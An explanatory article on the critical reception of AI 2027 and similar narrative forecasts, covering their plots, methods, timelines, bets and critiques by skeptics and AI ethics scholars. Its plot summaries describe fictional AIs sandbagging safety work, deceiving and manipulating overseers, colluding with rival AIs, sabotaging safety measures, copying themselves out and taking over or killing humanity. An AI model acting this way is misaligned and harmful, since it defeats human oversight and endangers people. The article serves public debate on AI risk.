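# How skeptics and AI ethics scholars received AI 2027 and similar narrative forecasts

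## What the scenarios say and what their authors claimed for them

A narrative forecast is a prediction in the form of a dated sequence of events, with actors and causes, instead of just a probability or date. In 2024 and 2025 several writers published narrative forecasts about artificial intelligence. In each, AI systems take over AI research, improve within a few years to superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task), and may then escape human control. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, put online on 3 April 2025.

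Two groups criticized these texts. Skeptics doubted the dates, the mechanisms or the methods, whatever they thought of AI risk in general. AI ethics scholars, who study AI's current harms, the labor behind it and the power it concentrates, often rejected talk of superintelligence altogether. The critics' disagreement with the scenario writers is partly about when things will happen, and partly about what kind of text a forecast in story form is and whether the story makes it better or worse as evidence.

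### Two forerunners

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to make AI follow human intent even when it is much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman course slides titled *Situational Awareness* (2024). On 4 June he released the 165-page essay the slides discuss, also titled *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), in which he gave his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), recommended the essay to a general audience as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversation but warned about how much speculation it contained. By then Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI),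 which Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the growth in the computing power and efficiency behind AI models, which he counts in orders of magnitude ("OOMs"), or tenfold increases. He says this growth took AI from roughly the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-schooler with GPT-4, and he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In his forecast, AI systems then automate AI research, companies race to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster, the contest with China sharpens, and the US government steps in with something like the Manhattan Project. The essay has no characters or scenes, but it belongs with the narrative forecasts because it presents events in order, with dates and causes. It is also openly a political program,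 in which Aschenbrenner tells the laboratories to lock down their secrets and the "free world" to prevail.

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* in February 2025. In it, an AI named U3 reaches superintelligence, quietly takes over its makers' computers, sabotages their safety measures and spreads copies of itself, some of them to rival countries. U3 then forges intelligence to start a war between major powers. It releases engineered diseases, including "mirror-life" pathogens, microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, and outgrows what is left of human government from hidden industrial bases. A few people survive in managed enclosures. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that includes an AI-voiced reading, introduced the story as "fictional yet plausible".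 That is a weaker claim than calling it probable, because a story can be plausible at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole.

### The plot of AI 2027

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often get it wrong. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Late in 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at AI research. The company hopes to create a feedback loop in which each AI speeds up the research that produces the next. By early 2026 Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of work achieves what would take a week and a half without AI. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, pools its researchers around one company, DeepCent, and builds them a giant datacenter at the Tianwan nuclear plant. Late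 in 2026 a cheaper Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In February China steals its weights, the file of numbers that holds what a model has learned. AI 2027 describes how the thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the 2.5-terabyte file in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. Agent-3 follows in March, and its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. In July OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI and sells a smaller version of the model to the public. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think roughly fifty times faster than people, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

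Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it. AI 2027 attributes this to training that rewards success at tasks but, outside a narrow checkable domain, cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with a drive to succeed and to advance AI research, and it treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Researchers notice that adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety work, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has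 to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story forks here, and in the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 arrives in November and wins the trust of the officials who consult it. By the end of 2028, new factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a common successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two AIs' goals rather than any human's. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

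In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches isolated copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the President merges the trailing American projects into OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. In July that system makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. Poverty ends, a bloodless coup topples the Chinese Communist Party around 2030, and a world government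 forms under American control. The power behind that government is a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials who command the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether they ever give that power up.

Whether AI 2027 ends in extinction or in a golden age under an unelected committee depends only on whether two committee members change sides.

### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI before leaving in 2024 and founding the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard. The fifth author, Scott Alexander, is a well-known blogger who volunteered to rewrite the group's material in an engaging style.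 In *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, he declined any credit for the forecast itself. The forecasters therefore supplied most of the content and Alexander much of the voice, which is relevant when critics ask what the prose adds.

The group wrote one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and then asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times over. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the arrival of AGI, also informed the text. According to Manifund's fundraising page *AI Futures Project*, these wargames last about four hours and have 8 to 14 players. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work.

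This method applies fully only to the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that they wrote the race ending from what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely lead from the same fork to humans staying in control. That question fixes the outcome in advance, so the two endings have different standing as forecasts, although the website presents them side by side as two buttons.

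### What the authors claimed for it

On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. They repeat the point in two appendices, where they say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch and think the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. They call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but think it is worth trying for the same reason armies game out a war over Taiwan. In their view, writing out the whole picture raises questions nobody had thought to ask, and concrete claims let people check years later who was right.

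Before publication, the AI Futures Project wrote that any forecast as specific as AI 2027 "will inevitably be inaccurate". The team regards its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because for those years it could extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, they think the progression from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that outclasses all humans could be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. The foreword, however, refers to the team's "excellent track record".

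The AI Futures Project invited disagreement and offered $100 for each error found, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. It named Clymer's story as an example that would have qualified as a rival scenario. Clymer's AI also takes over the world on a short schedule, so a scenario could apparently qualify without disputing that outcome or its timing.

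Five research supplements support the story. SHRM, an American human resources association, lists them with their authors: Dean on computing power and on security, Kokotajlo on the goals AIs might have, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on timelines, and Kokotajlo and Lifland on takeoff. The last two contain the argument for the dates. The story itself gives the conclusions with only short summaries of the reasoning.

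### The 2021 post as a track record

The track record is mainly one blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Kokotajlo published it on 6 August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then built a history of 2023 on it, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen, while reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone or prove a point". He expected events to diverge quickly from his text, and wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should first produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario of their own from 2021.

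Much of *What 2026 looks like* came true. It predicted chatbots that people pay for because they are fun, models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a fight between the United States and China over chip exports, and, by 2025, an industry more interested in letting models run longer before they answer than in making them bigger. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post year by year with Kokotajlo and found it "frighteningly accurate".

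Kokotajlo also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological territories. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he was still unsure how large the hidden effect of bots might be. He wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and overestimated how fast companies could build new chip factories. Astral Codex Ten notes that two events came earlier than the post predicted. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI reached human level at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025.

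The post's predictions about technology were more accurate than those about politics and heavy industry, with the export controls as the main exception. That matters for *AI 2027* because so much of its plot after early 2027 consists of committees, spies, treaties and robot factories. The post also stops before AI does any serious AI research, so its success cannot test the feedback loop on which the later scenario depends. Kokotajlo himself gives the record some weight, but a limited amount. He told Collier that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but has to get more technological transitions right.

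### Mode, median and the milestones

The title invites a simple reading, that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. What they meant depends on the difference between a mode and a median. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the mode. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs about some milestone:

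| Year | Chance it happens in that period | Chance it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
| 2029 | 10% | 59% |
| 2030–2032 | 19% | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster can consistently call 2027 the most likely year for the milestone and still put the odds at nearly two to one against reaching it by the end of that year.

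*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, by Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines supplement, gives the medians for the first milestone as 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. Every model-based forecast still had 2027 among the most likely years. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reported at the launch that Kokotajlo's own median for a different event, the "intelligence explosion", had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. On the blog, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures they could imagine. The scenario's front page had no note on modes and medians until 22 November 2025, when the year in the title was becoming a matter of public dispute.

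Those medians are for the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The supplement *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets the speed at thirty times that of the best engineer. Its definition includes running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no major break in supply chains. Without those assumptions, the predicted dates would be later.

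The supplement relies heavily on the time horizon to estimate dates. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a set success rate such as 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR found that horizons on coding tasks had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AIs in March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled human years. An AI that started with a one-hour horizon in April 2025 would need eleven doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At four months each, those doublings would take 44 months, until the end of 2028, but the scenario allows only 23. Its dates therefore depend on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The most technical critique focused on the equations behind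 that assumption.

Takeoff is the period that follows, in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities go from human level to far beyond it. For each step, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. To use invented numbers, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes the work ten times faster on average. The dates below come from the race ending, and the speeds come from a summary page by the AI Futures Project.

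| Milestone | Date in the story | Algorithmic progress, against humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 times as fast |
| Superhuman AI researcher (all cognitive research tasks) | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human) | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The dates in the top and bottom rows are nine months apart. A skeptic can accept the first date and reject the rest, or the reverse, because the two supplements rest on different evidence. The timelines forecast extends a measured trend, while the takeoff forecast multiplies estimates about systems that did not exist when it was written.

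### Forecast, advocacy fiction, hype

Readers have taken these texts in three ways. Evidence that counts heavily under one reading may count for nothing under another.

A scenario read as a forecast makes claims about dates and mechanisms that can be checked. *AI 2027*'s own authors have been checking theirs. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed they had predicted. It is hard to say what a miss means, though, because they disowned the details in advance. Kokotajlo grants that a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims.

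Read as advocacy fiction, a scenario is a story meant to make readers feel a danger and act on it. Its accuracy then matters less than what the plot leads people to want and whose decisions it features. *AI 2027* gives this reading some support, despite its disclaimers. Its authors hoped to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures", they added a hopeful ending because they wanted one, and Alexander wrote that he hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". An author can also believe a forecast and want it to move people, as Aschenbrenner plainly did.

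The charge of hype is that a scenario exaggerates what AI can do or soon will, and so adds to the value and authority of the companies that build it. One version of the charge concerns motive. Aschenbrenner is exposed to it because he has an AGI investment firm. *AI 2027* is less exposed. Its foreword disclaims any wish to hype AI, and its funding comes mainly from a charitable fund and one large individual donor, although Alexander's list of the project's people includes a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. The other version concerns effect, and sincerity is no defense against it, because a warning that a product may soon overpower humanity is also a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

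## First reactions from the press and skeptics, June 2024 to May 2025

Aschenbrenner's first critics criticized the graph behind his forecast. He had written that the forecast required no belief in science fiction, only in "straight lines on a graph".

### The reception of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner explains his method in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 100-fold over four years. Better algorithms, which need less computing for the same performance, had added about as much again. He multiplies the two gains into one quantity, "effective compute", and expects it to rise about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He finds a similar rise between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so he expects another equally large jump in ability.

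The two trends alone give a factor of 10,000. To reach 100,000, he needs the upper end of his range for hardware, which means a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He also counts on "unhobbling" to turn chatbots into something like remote workers, though his graph leaves out those gains. Unhobbling means changes such as giving a model tools or letting it reason in steps.

Gary Marcus (2024), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied the next day in *AGI by 2027?*. He objected that the graph plots effective compute against stages of schooling, with only an arbitrary link between them. He said GPT-4 could write an average term paper, but he would not have hired it as a lifeguard or to work in a grocery store. He compared the forecast to predicting a "trillion pound baby" by assuming that an infant will keep growing at its early rate. He still recommended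 the essay for its warning that nobody was prepared for AGI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more general case in *AI scaling myths*, which they published on 27 June 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They had drafted most of it before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. They point out that scaling laws describe how a model gets better at predicting the next word as it grows. Users care about what the model can do, and no law determines which new abilities a larger model will have. If models mostly learn tasks that their training data already contains, more data will eventually stop helping.

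More training data was also getting hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that all the speech on YouTube would yield far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the 15 trillion Meta had used to train Llama 3. They added that a trend can stop without warning, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s once manufacturers decided that more speed was not worthwhile. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and wrote that Aschenbrenner confused benchmark scores with real-world usefulness.

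The two sides disagreed less about data than they seemed to. Aschenbrenner also thought that training on ever more scraped text would hit a plateau "without something new". He expected researchers to find it, partly because people inside the companies were confident. He also argued that models could learn much more from limited data, by analogy with how a person learns from a dense mathematics textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor expected artificial training data to help in particular areas, perhaps including code, but not to replace human text in general.

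In August 2024 Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason. His evidence included results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also noted that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination" once in 165 pages. His political worry was that leaders who expect a contest for superintelligence to end within a few years can justify almost anything to win it, so a forecast that is wrong by ten years could do real damage.

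For a while, industry opinion shifted toward the skeptics. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that, until a month earlier, most of the industry had expected scaling to continue, but that three news reports in a row had then called this into question.

Later progress has made much of this criticism outdated. OpenAI's o3 model passed the human average on ARC that same December, and the claim that language models cannot reason is no longer a good argument against anyone's forecast dates. Marcus's complaint that no model of 2024 had improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors no longer applies either. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" and that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* credits Aschenbrenner's advice to trust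 the trendlines with "a remarkable track record".

The data shortage did not stop progress either, partly because companies trained models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Because this method went beyond scale, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about scale alone was never cleanly tested. Their point about benchmarks and usefulness has held up better, and critics raised it again as soon as AI 2027 appeared.

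### AI 2027 in the press

Kevin Roose profiled the AI Futures Project for the *New York Times* in the week of the launch. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the piece as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose called AI 2027 "rigorously researched science fiction" that uses its authors' best guesses as plot points. He asked Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, to review it. Farhadi said the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence", or in how AI was developing. The profile doesn't detail his objection, which makes it hard to test.

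Roose himself agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he was not convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills it needs for general intelligence. He also thought that writers who want a dramatic story may overlook dull outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well and causes little trouble. He still considered the exercise worth doing.

Kokotajlo told Roose that "we predict" AI will be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". He did not mention in that quotation that his own median was already 2028, or that Lifland's was later still. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog later accused him of telling everyone they had a year or two left, Kokotajlo called this uncharitable because the team had always published probability distributions. The team had done so, but the quotation that newspaper readers saw in April 2025 gave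 only a date.

Six days after the scenario came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published Max Harms's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). Harms predicted a backlash from people who do not know how to read a forecast, and wished the authors had predicted it more visibly themselves.

The report drew a large audience for a document of its kind. Within a few weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. In May Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, where the host, Ross Douthat, introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat said the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before his work and his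 children took his mind off them.

The most prominent reader was JD Vance, the US vice president. Marcus wrote that Vance "claims to have read it". The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said more cautiously that Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. These accounts are evidence of the scenario's reach, but they do not show that Vance believed the forecast or changed any policy because of it.

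### Marcus's critique

Kokotajlo told a worried reader that Marcus had read a draft of AI 2027 and liked it. Marcus writes in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that he read "a little piece" of the draft and at first liked the project because it drew attention to a real lack of preparation. By May 2025 he wished people would take it less seriously.

He thought it succeeded as a thriller. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified its literary devices. For example, the language starts out neutral and turns emotional, and the story cuts to the President's worries when a reader might ask how the next AI works. The footnotes and moving graphs reminded him of Michael Crichton. He complained that it relies on vivid detail where it should use probabilities. The authors describe one future without estimating how likely it is or comparing it with others, and people are bad at judging the odds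 of a story they can picture.

To show what was missing, he supposed that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives the whole story a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. The calculation is weak because he made up the 5% and the developments are not independent. An AI that is very good at research, for example, makes several of the later steps more likely. If each step had a 70% chance, the total would be about 6%. The result also applies only to the complete story, and AI could escape human control in many other ways.

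Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities is stronger when he discusses the timelines supplement, which he calls thoughtful. The supplement does give probability distributions, and Marcus reads them as showing that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, with later dates quite possible. Its medians, which run from 2028 to 2033, support his reading. The plot also requires an AI with its own drives, a theft by China and a particular committee vote, and most of these have no stated probability.

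Marcus also asked where the successive Agents come from, and found no mechanism, only stronger models with new names. He granted that artificial training data had brought considerable gains in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. He was less fair to "neuralese recurrence", which he dismissed with "whatever that is" although he had quoted AI 2027's explanation that the AI reasons through a channel that carries more information than written text.

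His near-term predictions have held up less well than his criticism of the method. He thought systems like Agent-1 would probably stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years, but coding agents were in wide use within about a year.

### Advocacy and hype

Marcus assumed that AI 2027 was meant to frighten people into action, and he mostly approved. Other critics objected to that aim. Emily Bender, a linguist whose view fits with those of the AI ethics scholars, wrote in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that the polished website was "a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers".

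The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had supplied the financial background to this charge sixteen months before AI 2027 appeared. Her Techdirt article *2023* described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine". By her count, organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. Roose noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland both have ties to the movement.

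The funding explains why so many organizations exist to repeat and amplify a scenario like this one. It is poor evidence about whether the scenario is right, since people can also fund work because they find the risk credible. It also doesn't show that the organizations are centrally directed. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field contains hundreds of separate entities, from university laboratories to blogs.

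The authors' actions are better evidence, and they support part of the charge. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described his role as "writing and publicity work". On its Manifund fundraising page, the team lists recommendations for making AGI go better alongside the forecasts, and reports that two people said the group's wargame had led them to change careers. On 9 July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Foster describes in *Automating Humanity's Doom* as a blueprint for its best case.

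Kokotajlo, however, says his first priority is to be correct, his second is to explain the ideas engagingly to a wide audience, and his third, "maybe", is to reach powerful people. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog urged him to form a political action committee and start a TikTok channel, he replied that other people would do the advocacy better. He also said that some critics accused him of panicking and others of not panicking enough. The group did campaign for attention in 2025, and its policy program grew afterward. That makes it an advocate of a kind, but it does not show that the authors skewed their forecast dates to support its advocacy.

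Marcus, too, criticized such scenarios as hype, calling them "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is near. He also thought that a plot built on U.S.-China rivalry would encourage hawks in both countries to fund a faster race.

*AGI: Probably Not 2027*, a blog post from August 2025, makes the charge in financial terms. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was trying to raise $40 billion, which would last five years at that rate. Competition keeps chatbot prices down, the author argues, so investors can expect a good return only if future research pays off enormously. It does in AI 2027, where OpenBrain, which the author takes to be a lightly disguised OpenAI, stays ahead of every rival and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027.

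This account of motive is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's record. He left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and he refused to sign its agreement not to criticize the company. The post's author accepts that Kokotajlo is probably sincere, but suggests that he is limited by his former employer's view of the world. The scenario is also an odd thing to show an investor, because in one ending the AI kills nearly everyone.

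The charge about the scenario's effect is harder to dismiss, since an investor could believe the first half and ignore the rest. But Marcus names nobody who invested because of AI 2027, and his post relies on the scenario's resemblance to a pitch. Investors also needed little encouragement. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had never made a product, was already valued at $30 billion. By 2026 Kayser-Bril, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, was making the accusation against the industry itself, which he says floods public debate with possible future risks. The accusation fits companies that talk about extinction while selling AI better than it fits the nonprofit behind AI 2027, which has no product to sell.

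### The authors' first replies and their bets

A few weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues answered their critics in a post called *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Many readers doubted that China would stay behind in AI. The authors promised a fuller argument and replied briefly that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. That reply works only if the takeoff is as fast as they say, so it could not persuade anyone who doubted that.

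AI 2027 made a checkable prediction about public opinion. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the scenario has only 4% of them naming AI in 2027. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought this underestimated how people would react to AIs that can hack on their own. Harms, by contrast, expected that the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. The authors kept their figure. They argued that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the poll's results are hard to shift, since climate change had scored only 1% a month earlier.

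Philip also expected AI to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028 but still have odd weaknesses, because specialists and firms hold some of the necessary knowledge and will ration it. He thought the timelines supplement's threshold of an 80% success rate was far too low for unsupervised work. An AI that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will complete ten in a row about one time in nine. Lifland replied that the supplement estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work and adds time for it. Philip answered that it ignored two of his four concerns and assumed away a third.

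The software engineer Steve Newman argued against AI 2027's fast takeoff using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. For research to go 250 times faster, as AI 2027 projects by November 2027, no more than 0.4% of the work can stay at its old pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who argued that if AIs are better than the best people at every part of the research, no slow human part remains and the only serious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. He guessed that the best researchers get ten times as much out of a given amount of computing as the typical employee of an AI company, and that a superhuman AI might get a hundred times as much as the best researchers. This answers Newman's objection as stated, but it makes the takeoff depend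 on a guess about skill far beyond anything observed in people.

AI 2027 was more persuasive on economic shocks. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that President Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI datacenter by 15–17% or more. Since the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, an increase of that size would delay this growth by roughly six weeks.

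A writer named Yitzi published a rival scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen, and used it to explain why their median dates were later than their modal dates. If three such shocks each have an independent 30% chance, a story made of the most likely events leaves out all three, yet the chance that at least one occurs is 66%. The explanation is good, but it also implies that a story built this way will tend to predict events too early.

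Peter Johnson had found that their superexponential curve was so strong that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. They also conceded to him that they had built that part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty way" and said that another method had influenced them more.

The authors had also invited skeptics to bet against them, and by the time of the post they had confirmed two bets.

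| Skeptic | What the skeptic bets | Stakes | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Basch | AI will not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028 | $100 each way | Guillermo Rauch |
| Jan Kulveit | As of April 2028, AI 2027 will not have been as accurate as *What 2026 looks like* | Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins | Some of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AIs of the day |

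The sums are small, but the odds show how confident a bettor would need to be. An even bet that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028 makes sense only for someone who thinks that at least 50% likely. Lifland's median was 2030, so by his own published forecast Basch had the better side. Kulveit's terms favor the authors if they see more than a one-in-nine chance that AI 2027 will prove as accurate as the 2021 post. Whoever wrote the reply disagreed with Kokotajlo about this bet and joked that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan".

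## AI ethics scholars' reading: science fiction, ideology and missing politics

Basch and Kulveit accepted AI 2027's invitation to disagree and put money on the outcome, but Emily Bender and Alex Hanna thought the invitation was part of the problem. Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. On 21 April 2025, eighteen days after AI 2027 came out, Bender and Hanna (2025) read long stretches of it aloud and mocked them in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast. "It's just science fiction," Bender said. Their objections are scattered among jokes and vary a good deal in quality.

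### Text, understanding and made-up numbers

Bender picked out a footnote in which Kokotajlo and colleagues decline to discuss whether AIs truly understand anything and tell readers who doubt it to pretend the text reads "behaves as if it understands". She said this sidesteps what language models are, which she calls "synthetic text extruding machines". They have learned which pieces of text tend to follow which, and they produce text that follows the same patterns. Bender said the substitution matters because someone who trusts the output is in a very different position from someone who knows it is only synthetic text.

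Bender's point is true, but it concerns the people who read the output, and most of the plot depends on what the AIs do. A program that finds a security flaw in a server gets in whether or not it understands servers. The story supports Bender's point where trust does matter, since the officials in the race ending are ruined by believing what Agent-5 tells them.

Bender's argument damages the forecast only if a machine of this kind also cannot do the work. She claimed this about programming, saying that AI 2027 treats a computer science degree as if it taught only the syntax of programming languages, and not testing, software engineering or algorithm design. That claim looks wrong now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2026 Hanna objected instead to the tests. Scores on SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix real software faults, had risen from 2% in late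 2023 to 93.9%, but she doubted that they measured anything outside the test. Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data. Both are fair complaints about a benchmark, but they do not undercut the evidence from code that companies actually use.

Bender explained "neuralese" better than Marcus did. She correctly said that the model would pass its internal vectors (lists of numbers) back into itself without first turning them into words, and that the danger in the story is that people cannot read them. She objected to the scenario's vocabulary. AI 2027 treats a model's written steps as thinking, refers to "drives" and "LLM psychology", and puts some of these words in what she called defensive scare quotes, which let a writer use a word while disowning it. Such words make it easier for a reader to accept Agent-4 as a villain with motives. But AI 2027 also explains how training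 could produce those motives, and Bender and Hanna gave that explanation only a few words.

Hanna called the numbers "completely made up". Her example was the computing power used to train Agent-1, which AI 2027 puts at 3 × 10²⁷ operations, 150 times its estimate for GPT-4. She saw no source for it, and thought companies such as Microsoft were already cutting back on data centers. But Dean had written a supplement on computing power, and the companies went on to build more data centers. When the two hosts reached the timelines supplement, Hanna mistook its co-author FutureSearch for an AI model, and they then went back to the story.

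The charge fits other figures much better. Nobody derived the 10,000 protesters, the 6–4 vote or the administration's list of priorities, on which AI rises from fifth place to second. A guess can still be useful if the forecaster states it as a probability, because others can score it later. A head count in a story isn't stated that way, and it looks more solid than it is because it appears next to charts of measured data.

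### China

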